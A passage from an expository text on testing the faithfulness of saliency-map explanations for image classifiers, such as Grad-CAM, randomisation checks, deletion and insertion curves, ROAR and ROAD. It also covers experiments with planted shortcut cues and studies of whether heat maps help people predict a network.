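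The same map can do well on one of these scores and badly on another. Suppose a photograph has four equal regions, a boat fills the first two, and the heat in the four regions is 4, 0, 3 and 3. The peak is on the boat, so the map passes the pointing game. The boat contains 4 of the 10 units of heat, so the energy score is 0.4. With a cut-off at half the maximum, the map marks the first, third and fourth regions. The marked area and the boat overlap in one region and together cover all four, so the IoU is 0.25.

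All three scores measure plausibility, because they are based on the assumption that the network should have used the object. A test of faithfulness would need an outline of what the network did use, which nobody can draw unless they planted the cue themselves. Draelos and Carin point out that if people could draw such an outline, they would not need explanation methods.

Draelos and Carin's own results show that overlap can favour the less faithful method. On the networks for which they had proved HiResCAM correct, they computed the IoU of both methods' maps, using the best cut-off for each method, class and network. On Pascal VOC, the mean IoU for the ResNet-34 variant was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM. Grad-CAM scored higher on 13 of the 20 classes and HiResCAM on five. For the DenseNet-121 variant, the means were 29.4% and 28.9%. They suggest that Grad-CAM scores higher because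 it spreads heat beyond the locations the network used, and so happens to cover more of the object.

They also propose using a low IoU to learn about the network when the method is already known to be faithful, and they take their low scores as a sign that both networks made some use of the background. But a network that recognised aeroplanes only by their wings would also get a low IoU. The share of heat inside the outline separates these cases better, since it would be high for the wings and low for the background.

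### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that need no outlines. Both rest on the idea that if a map explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map.

In the weight test, they replaced the network's weights with random values, starting at the last layer and working back to the first, and compared each new map with the original. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess the labels of new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. The weight test needs only a few extra maps per photograph, but the label test needs a second trained network.

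Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The clean line drawings that guided backpropagation produces therefore depend little on training. Adebayo and colleagues compare them to the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

Two other methods gave mixed results. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients does much the same, but averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. Randomising the weights scrambled the signs in these maps, but the outline of a bird remained visible because the gradients are multiplied by the photograph's pixel values. In pictures of handwritten digits on a black background, the product is zero everywhere outside the digit, whatever the weights.

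Whether such a method passes depends on how the researcher measures similarity. For these two, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately when it included signs, but not when it used absolute values. Grad-CAM's pass also depends on the measure. Its maps for an ImageNet network scored about as high on structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look, as those of the two methods that failed.

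Researchers still use the weight test. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease recognition, applied it to 40 images of apple plants. The correlation between Grad-CAM's new and original maps fell to 0.39 when the last layer's weights were randomised and to 0.18 when all the network's weights were. The study also tested SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image. Its correlation was still 0.81 after the last layer and the block before it were randomised, so much of the map came from the image rather than from what the classifier had learned.

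#### The task affects the result

A trained network and a random one may produce similar maps because the images contain little else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) gives the example of a picture that contains only a single digit. Even a random network responds mainly to the digit, and a trained network should use the digit too, so similar maps are not evidence against the method in this case.

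They therefore built tasks in which a correct map had to differ from a random network's map. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In the published examples, guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted both halves for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. Both methods pass these tests. The evidence is example maps rather than a count over many images, but a few clear cases are enough to show that guided backpropagation can depend on the trained weights.

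The effect of randomisation also depends on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, scored how strongly randomisation changed the maps of four methods on three object detectors. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation and its smoothed version scored 1, while the two versions of integrated gradients scored 5. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods are the same on that network. The researchers assigned the scores by inspecting 15 detections themselves, but the equivalence of the two methods on EfficientDet-D0 does not depend on that sample.

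#### Passing is not enough

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls these checks necessary but not sufficient. A map that does not depend on the weights cannot explain the network, but a map can depend on them and still be wrong. In the earlier network with two cells, Grad-CAM wrongly marks the right one. If randomisation changes the weights from (2, 0) to (−1, −2), their average becomes −1.5 and the map goes blank. Grad-CAM passes the check because the map has changed, even though the original was wrong. This also happens in trained networks. Grad-CAM passes the tests of Adebayo and colleagues, but it highlighted the part of the image that the masked VGG network could not see.

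*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running every analysis, not just heat maps, on a randomised network as well and treating the result as the null hypothesis. For probes, this eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced other effects. If a probe detects wheels almost as well from a random network's activations as from the trained network's, the trained network's activations may contain little about wheels beyond what was already easy to read from the photograph.

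### Deletion and insertion

To test whether the network used a region, one has to change it. A deletion test removes regions from the photograph, from most to least important according to the map, and records the probability of the class after each step. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred photograph and restores the regions in the same order. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both tests in 2018. Researchers usually summarize each test by the area under its probability curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion. Concept deletion applies the same idea to directions in a hidden layer.

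The boat on water from the example of Shapley values shows how the curves work. The probability of "boat" was 0.9 for the whole image, 0.6 with only the water visible, 0.3 with only the boat and 0.1 with neither. Add a region of sky that has no effect, and compare three maps that rank the regions differently:

| Order of importance | Deletion curve | Area | Insertion curve | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
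| Water, boat, sky | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Boat, water, sky | 0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.57 |
| Sky, boat, water | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.30 |

Each area equals the average height of its curve. For the first deletion curve, the three steps have average heights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, so the area is 0.9 / 3 = 0.30. The second map would score better on overlap with the boat's outline, but the first scores better on both curves. The ranking from the curves is correct because this network depends more on the water.

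The deletion and insertion tests can also contradict each other. Suppose a photograph shows two boats on water, and the network's probability is 0.5 for one or both boats without the water, 0.2 for the water alone, and 0.9 for the water with one or both boats. Deleting one boat leaves the probability at 0.9, while deleting the water lowers it to 0.5, so a deletion test ranks the water first. Restoring one boat to a blank image gives 0.5, while restoring the water gives 0.2, so an insertion test ranks the boat first.

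Neither ranking is a mistake, because the boat does more on its own to support the answer, while the answer depends more on the water. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that measures of these two properties can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A third measure, which checks how well a map predicts the effects of small changes, can contradict both. They conclude that the choice of measure must depend on what the explanation claims and what people will use it for. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number, which is convenient for ranking methods but hides such disagreement.

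Every removed pixel also needs a replacement. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses zeros for deletion and a blurred copy for insertion. *FRInGe* (2026) uses a blurred copy for both, averaging over a window about a tenth as wide as the image. The choice affects what the test removes. Blurred sea is still blue, so a network that relies on that colour might hardly react, whereas black removes the colour but adds a dark shape.

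Some newer methods produce their maps by optimising these scores. The search by Gu and colleagues, for example, maximises the height of an insertion curve. This is a sensible way to find regions that are enough for the network to give its answer, but a high insertion score then mostly confirms that the search worked. A fairer comparison with other methods would replace the hidden pixels with something the search had not used.

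### ROAR: retraining without the marked pixels

Removing pixels makes a photograph unnatural, which can itself lower a network's accuracy. To measure this effect, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, so the original network had failed mainly because the images were unlike those it was trained on.

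Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test photograph.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each photograph with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training photographs and measure its accuracy on the altered test photographs. Repeat this five times and average the results.
4. Do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. The faster accuracy falls, the better the map.

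One check of the test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative, and the worst possible ranking. When features were removed without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the 12 useless features had been removed.

On three photo datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine maps from 15 noisy copies of each image did much better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of the maps, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the maps themselves, did not beat the random ranking. Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM.

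ROAR has a serious weakness as a test of what a particular network used, because it measures the accuracy of a different network. Suppose a classifier recognises boats only by the water, and a faithful map marks the water. ROAR removes the water and trains a new network, which can learn to recognise hulls instead. Accuracy stays high, and the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can have this effect, and they remove increasing shares of the pixels so that a sudden drop in accuracy will reveal it. This helps to show how much information the photographs contain, but not which part the original network relied on.

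### ROAD: filling the holes realistically

The shape of the holes can also reveal an image's class. If a map covers a horse exactly, removing the marked pixels leaves a horse-shaped hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on these shapes, or masks, alone. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A retrained network can therefore stay accurate by using the shape of the holes, and the test then underrates a good map.

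Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the holes hard to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{\text{missing}} = \tfrac16\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

When neighbouring pixels are also missing, a computer solves all the equations together. Adding a little random noise then keeps the network from detecting the pattern.

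Rong and colleagues tested this by ranking eight methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed replacement colour and retraining, and 0.61 with the new filling. Retraining also became largely unnecessary, since the rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. Testing one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR.

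ROAD can test the original network, so it is better suited than ROAR to finding out what a network used. But its method of filling in removed pixels works best when those pixels are scattered. It fills a large hole with a smooth smear, which may again be unlike the images the network was trained on.

### Smooth maps have an advantage

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring a map usually improves its score, even though blurring uses only the map and so cannot add information about the network. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78, across nine kinds of map, three image datasets and three degrees of removal.

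ROAR probably favours solid regions over scattered pixels because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so scattered holes remove little information and a solid hole removes a lot. Song and colleagues showed this with two random controls on bird photographs. When they removed half the pixels at random, a retrained network was still 71.0% accurate. When they removed a single random rectangle of the same area instead, accuracy was 28.2%. Neither control depends on the classifier, but the rectangle scores far better under ROAR.

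This matters for Grad-CAM, whose maps are always smooth because they come from a coarse grid. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that Grad-CAM slightly outperformed the paper's own method, which produces more detailed maps, on ROAR. Smoothing the detailed maps removed most of the difference. Beating randomly chosen pixels is therefore weak evidence for Grad-CAM, and a fair random control has to be as smooth as the map.

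### Seven methods on breast MRI

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how much such choices matter in a medical application. They used 1,022 single-breast MRI scans, each labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained a vision transformer on 792 scans, used 114 for validation and tested the maps on the remaining 116. The network classified 57% of the test scans correctly. They argue that this accuracy does not invalidate the comparison, because a map should be faithful to a poor network as well as to a good one.

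Two of the seven methods use only the transformer's attention weights. Last-layer Attention shows how strongly the class token attends to each patch in the last layer, and Attention Rollout combines the weights of all layers. Grad-SAM, GMAR and Gradient Attention Rollout also use the gradient of a class score. The other two are versions of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM adapted to transformers.

The researchers removed patches in steps of 5%, using four methods. Three replaced the patches with an extremely dark value, an extremely bright value or the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patches from the transformer's calculations. For the methods that explain a particular class, the table gives the area under the deletion curve, averaged over the three classes, with lower values being better.

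| Method | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the results of every method were barely distinguishable from those of a random order. The black value lay far outside the range of real scans, so confidence probably collapsed wherever the patches were. Attention masking separated the methods from the random order most clearly, and Poolpol and colleagues consider it the most principled choice.

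They conclude that rankings depend strongly on how patches are removed, but these figures support a weaker claim. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM came first and second every time, with overlapping confidence intervals, and HiResCAM always came last. The removal method mainly affected how far the methods were from the random order.

Other choices changed the ranking more. The next table uses attention masking throughout. Its last two columns are for class-independent versions of the maps, which the researchers made by averaging over the three classes to allow a fair comparison with the two methods that use only attention.

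| Method | Deletion | Deletion, first 30% | Insertion | Deletion, no class | Insertion, no class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.173 | 0.505 | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.110 | 0.621 | 0.409 | 0.537 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.117 | 0.637 | 0.475 | 0.528 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.133 | 0.583 | 0.421 | 0.568 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.142 | 0.525 | 0.403 | 0.539 |
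| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.151 | 0.531 | 0.444 | 0.531 |
| Last-layer Attention | – | – | – | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Attention Rollout | – | – | – | 0.413 | 0.565 |

GMAR's deletion score here is 0.445, but the paper's comparison of replacements gives 0.412 for what seems to be the same test. It is therefore unclear whether GMAR ranks above or below HiResCAM.

HiResCAM did poorly on the full deletion curve but came third on insertion and on the first 30% of deletion. Its maps may pick out the most important patches well but rank the rest badly. The score on the first 30% is more relevant for a doctor who looks only at the brightest spot.

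Removing the class changed the results most. Grad-CAM tied for first place on deletion when it explained a particular class, but after averaging over classes it was the worst method and barely better than random. The methods based only on attention then did about as well as the best of the others. If Grad-CAM for "malignant" were compared with a plain attention map, its advantage would therefore come partly from knowing the class and couldn't all be credited to its formula.

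The maps' appearance poorly predicted these scores. In a malignant example, all the class-specific methods marked the lesion, and Grad-CAM's map was the most diffuse. The study covers only one network and one task, so it does not show that Grad-CAM is generally better than HiResCAM on transformers.

### When methods disagree about one photograph

Different explanation methods often highlight different regions of the same photograph. Somani and Prasad, in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, found that the intersection over union (IoU) between Grad-CAM's region and LIME's was often below 0.4 for a ResNet-50 on Pascal VOC. They treat agreement between methods as a sign of stability but stress that it is not ground truth.

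Agreement between heat maps is an imperfect sign of stability. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ share most of their calculation, so they can agree because they make the same mistake. Maps can also differ and all be correct, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, LIME hides whole patches, and Finer-CAM compares two classes.

Tests of faithfulness and plausibility can rank the same method very differently. VarGrad was among the best methods on ROAR, which tests faithfulness. But when Somani and Prasad tested plausibility by comparing maps with outlines of objects, VarGrad shared the lowest score on Pascal VOC, with a mean IoU of 0.40 against 0.70 for Grad-CAM. Anyone who always chose the map that overlaps best with the object would be following the plausibility test whenever the two disagreed.

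If one heat map marks a ship's hull and another marks the water, a researcher can test them directly by removing the hull alone, the water alone, and then both, and comparing the class scores.

### An order for the tests

The tests fit together in this order:

1. State the claim first. Name the network, layer, class and method, and say whether the marked region is supposed to be enough for the answer or necessary for it. For a question about why one class beat another, use the difference between their scores.
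2. If outlines of the object exist, measure the overlap and report it as plausibility.
3. Randomise the weights from the last layer backwards. If the map hardly changes, repeat the test on images with a second, irrelevant object. Reject the method for this network if the map still does not change.
4. Compute deletion and insertion curves on the original network with at least two replacements, one of them realistic. For a transformer, include attention masking.
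5. Compute the same curves for a random map that is equally smooth. A map made for a different photograph is a convenient choice, since it comes from the same grid and has the same tendency to favour the centre. If the real map does not clearly beat it, the test gives no support to the claim.
6. Where two maps disagree, remove the regions on which they differ, separately and together.

Retraining belongs in this list only if the question is how much information a region contains for any network.

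The results should give the deletion and insertion scores separately, with confidence intervals and the random map's scores. Readers also need to know the number of photographs, the size of the removed regions, what replaced them, and whether the recorded probability was for the predicted class or the true one. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth each method's maps are. If the researcher tried several layers or methods before choosing a map, the report should list them all with their scores.

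## Trying explanations on networks with a known shortcut

Nobody knows for certain what a network used to classify ordinary photographs, so researchers can test explanations by planting a cue. They add a mark to every training image of one class and train a network on the images. They then check that the network relies on the mark, since it may not use it, and see whether an explanation reveals it. Ideally, whoever examines the explanation should not know what the cue is, because people examining a new network don't know its shortcuts either.

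### Tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted cues in three sets of images. One set had 12,282 training X-rays of children's hands, which the network sorted into five age groups. The others were knee X-rays graded for arthritis and photographs of ten dog breeds. The cues were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background, and each appeared with only one class, such as "pre-puberty" for the hands.

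To measure reliance, they took images that lacked the cue and that the network did not assign to the cue's class, then added the cue. The score is the fraction of these images that the network then assigned to that class. For example, if adding a tag to 200 hand X-rays changes the network's answer to "pre-puberty" for 180 of them, the score is 0.9. They counted a network as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

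They tested four heat-map methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation), but not Grad-CAM. They compared maps by structural similarity, treating 0.2–0.4 as weak, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays. A "tag-only map" has heat only on the tag.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
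|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, and tag-only map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Shortcut and normal networks, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Shortcut and normal networks, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and tag-only map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that the maps marked the tag when it was in the picture and the network relied on it. For the blurred background, the corresponding scores were only 0.13–0.35 across all three sets of images.

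The second row is for someone who does not know about the tag and looks only at untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that this person cannot rely on the maps for a warning. The figures support this conclusion less clearly than the researchers suggest, because a similarity of 0.35–0.39 is weak on their own scale, so the two networks' maps did differ. But the maps of two normal networks might differ as much, and a user usually has only one network, so cannot make the comparison.

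The last row shows false alarms, in which normal networks' maps resembled the tag-only map although these networks did not rely on the tag. For plain gradients on the dog photographs, the normal networks' maps matched the tag-only map slightly better than the shortcut networks' maps did (0.76 against 0.71). Heat on a tag is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on it. Guided backpropagation, which failed the randomisation tests, had the highest score in every row, as one would expect of a method that draws the tag's edges for any network.

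### Concepts and influential training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV. It detected the network's reliance on the tag or the stripes when they supplied either as a concept, but it did not detect the blur. They then tested only anatomical concepts that a radiologist would inspect, such as the finger joints and the wrist. With these concepts, a significance test could not distinguish the shortcut network from a normal one, so a user who tested every medically sensible concept could still miss the tag. TCAV did raise fewer false alarms than the heat maps.

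ACE proposes concepts by itself, but this does not reliably remove the need to guess. Its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and did not work for stripes or blur.

The third explanation, influence functions, ranks training images by how much each one affected the network's error on a test image. When the test image had the cue, more of the top-ranked training images also had it if the network relied on the cue. This worked even for blur, but someone had to choose a test image with the cue and notice what the top-ranked images had in common. A common quality measure for such rankings is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's true class. This share also rose for shortcut networks, making the defective networks look better.

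### Asking people whether to use the network

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend using a network that classifies dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
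|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who were warned and saw TCAV's results rejected the shortcut network. Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject it, which is the paper's main evidence that these methods fail in practice. But the explanations may have had some effect, since unwarned people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the shortcut network 3 and the normal one 4, while people who saw no explanation rated both 4.

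Whether someone would recommend a network is also an uncertain measure of whether they have noticed its shortcut. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in its pilot studies judged a network fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of the 200 participants may likewise have noticed the shortcut and not minded it.

### A trained classifier in place of the person

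Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They first showed that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In a test on simple shapes, ideal heat maps, which marked exactly what each network used, scored 1.000 on the measure in the first row of the heat-map table, while maps of pure noise scored 0.965.

They proposed a different test:

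1. For each cue, train 100 networks that rely on it and 100 that do not.
2. Compute explanations for 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network produced it.
3. Test this classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 50% is chance.

The images came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of computer-generated shapes. The cues were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. The explanation methods were integrated gradients, which produced the heat maps; TracInCP, which ranks influential training images; and CME, which extracts concepts from a network's activations.

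| Explanation | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Influential images | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| Concepts | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 59.5% | 72.0% | 56.9% |

Every score is above chance, so the explanations contain information about the shortcut. On 3dshapes, heat maps revealed the shortcut at least 98% of the time, even for images that lacked the cue and came from classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these maps that would let a person detect the shortcut, and they conclude that people often cannot perceive the information.

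The classifier must have used something other than heat on the cue. In the test with ideal maps, accuracy on images without the cue was only 49%, because an ideal map for such an image looks the same for both kinds of network. Real maps did much better on 3dshapes, perhaps because learning the cue changes a network's filters in ways that affect all its maps. If so, the maps can help sort networks by how they were trained, but they don't explain what the networks use.

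The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Adebayo's group asked whether an explanation would alert a person who has one network and no examples of the fault. Cardozo's group asked whether a classifier can learn to tell the two kinds of network apart by their explanations, given 140 labelled networks, half of which have the same fault it must detect. The cue is "unknown" in the second study only in that nobody tells the classifier where to look. A harder test would be to train the classifier on networks that rely on squares or stripes and then test it on networks that rely on noise.

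### A white square in the corner

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook written mostly by the AI model Claude Sonnet 5, describes a small experiment that includes Grad-CAM. Two networks learned to tell cats from cars using 300 small photographs of each. For one network, every training photograph of a car had a 5 × 5 pixel white square in the top left corner. This network was right on 98.0% of test photographs with the square and 63.0% without it, so it clearly relied on the square. The normal network scored 83.5% with the square and 86.5% without it.

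The next table shows how often the highest value of each map fell inside the square's 25 pixels. A pixel chosen at random would fall there about 2% of the time.

| Network | Test images | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | With the square | 0% | 0% |
| Shortcut | With the square | 96% | 100% |
| Shortcut | Without the square | 56% | 92% |

On images with the square, both methods found the shortcut, and neither wrongly indicated one in the normal network. This result is much better than the X-ray study's, but the task was easier because the network was tiny and the bright mark was always in the same place.

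The 92% is harder to interpret because Grad-CAM was marking a corner that contained nothing unusual. Birchfield counts this as detection and calls Grad-CAM the more trustworthy method when the cue is absent. This is reasonable as a claim about the network, because adding a white square to the corner would change the answer, so the network uses that region. An empty corner could even be evidence for "cat", since no cat had a square during training.

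The same map may be wrong as an explanation of a single photograph. If the network classifies an unmarked photograph as "car", the map seems to show that something in the corner raised the car score, but there is no square in that corner. This is less of a problem for the plain gradient, which indicates only that a small change in the corner would affect the score.

The peak could also be an artefact. If the evidence in every cell counts against the class, ReLU sets the whole map to zero, and common software then reports the first cell as the maximum. That cell is in the top left corner, where the square would be. The book does not say how blank maps were handled and gives no figure for the normal network on images without the square. Repeating the experiment with the square in the bottom right corner would settle this. If the peaks on clean images moved there too, they would reflect what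 the network had learned.

Even if the 92% is genuine, a user would learn only that the top left corner matters. A clean photograph doesn't contain the white square, so the user would have to look through the training images to find what is unusual about that corner.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, automate part of that search. Their method measures how similarly a training image and the test image would change the network's weights, and computes which pixels of the training image most affect that similarity. The map is drawn on the training image, so it could mark a patch that the test image lacks. They report that the method revealed patch-based shortcuts that conventional methods had missed.

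### Whether people can predict the network

If an explanation shows people what a network uses, they should become better at predicting its answers. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 people. In each of three rounds, they studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without seeing any explanation. Some people saw a heat map with each studied image, some saw no map, and some saw an uninformative map that did not depend on the network.

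One network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another sorted leaves into two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third, a ResNet-50, often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the share of correct predictions in the last round.

| Maps seen during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
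| Uninformative map | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Plain gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Grad-CAM helped a great deal with the huskies and wolves. For the leaves, SmoothGrad and plain gradients had a statistically significant benefit, but Grad-CAM did not. No method helped significantly with the foxes.

The first result shows that people can learn about a shortcut from heat maps without knowing in advance what it is. But these participants saw images that contained the cue, unlike someone looking at untagged X-rays. Half of the network's answers were also wrong, so participants could see that the network was not relying on the animal. And the background is a separate region, which a heat map can easily mark.

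The foxes are harder because the evidence for both species is in the same places. A map that marks the ears doesn't show whether the network used their shape, size or colour. Colin and colleagues found that maps became less useful as the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Scores on the deletion test, a test of faithfulness, did not predict which methods helped people, and if anything the relation was slightly negative.

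People also tend to believe a network that comes with an explanation. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 people each. When people saw one Grad-CAM map for a network's answer about a bird species, they believed wrong answers almost as often as right ones (67.2% and 72.4% of the time).

In another task, people saw unlabeled Grad-CAM maps for four possible species and had to choose the map for the correct one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network's answer was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong. When asked instead which species the network had chosen, they were correct 69.2% of the time when its answer was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. The maps therefore helped people identify the network's answer even when it was wrong, but not recognize that it was wrong. People's confidence in the answer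 was almost unrelated to how well the map overlapped with the object.

Concept explanations have not clearly done better. In their main study, Sixt and colleagues asked 240 people which attributes mattered to a network that distinguished two kinds of abstract animal made of blocks. The position of the legs defined the kind, but colour and block shape were correlated with it in the training data. Because a program generated the images, the researchers could change one attribute at a time and measure how much the network relied on it. Changing the legs reversed the network's answer in 41.7% of cases, colour in 7.1%, block shape in 3.9%, and the background, which was unrelated to the kind of animal, in 2.6%.

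The number of reversals differed little between shape and background, so the researchers also checked whether changes pushed the score in a consistent direction. A straight line fitted to the changes explained 75% of the variation in the score for colour, 31% for shape and under 1% for background. This check is useful in any test on altered images, because some answers will change by chance.

One group of participants saw concepts found by factorising the network's activations. A second saw counterfactuals, which are versions of an image altered until the network's answer changes. A third saw only a grid of 50 images sorted by class score. The grid worked better than the concepts and about as well as the counterfactuals, although counterfactuals made some attributes easier to identify. Colour and shape cover the same pixels as the animal, so a method that highlights regions is unlikely to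 separate them.

### Explanation or altered image

Heat maps are most useful for finding a shortcut when the cue occupies its own region of the image and the user looks at images that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues add that the map should be for the class the network associates with the cue. A map for "post-puberty", for example, may not show a tag that the network associates with "pre-puberty". Since nobody knows the right class or images in advance, it makes sense to look at many maps for every class and include the network's mistakes, as the researchers did in the doctor–nurse case.

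A cue that appears in only a few photographs is easy to miss this way. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) therefore divides each image into segments, averages the heat in each one and collects the results in a table. This revealed shortcuts that were present in only a small fraction of the paper's test images.

Once someone can name a suspected cue, altering images tests it better than an explanation does. Adebayo's group used this kind of check to confirm their shortcuts. A researcher can paste the tag onto X-rays from other classes and count how many predictions change, then remove the tag from the images that have it. Pasting an unfamiliar mark of the same size in the same place serves as a control, because any addition makes an image unusual. Even Birchfield's normal network lost three points of accuracy when the square appeared.

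Altered images are also better for testing whether a network relies on blur, colour or texture, which heat maps hardly reveal. A researcher can blur the backgrounds of a hundred photographs in minutes and does not have to interpret a heat map afterwards. It would be sensible to test a medical network on a standard list of such changes, even if its heat maps look normal.

Neither approach will find a cue that nobody has thought of and that no map shows. Testing the network on images from another source can still reveal that something is wrong, because accuracy can drop sharply when a cue disappears or becomes more or less common, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes. If a network for hand X-rays does much worse at a second hospital, the next step is to look for differences between the two hospitals' images, and then to add or remove each one in turn.

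## What can and cannot be proved about an explanation

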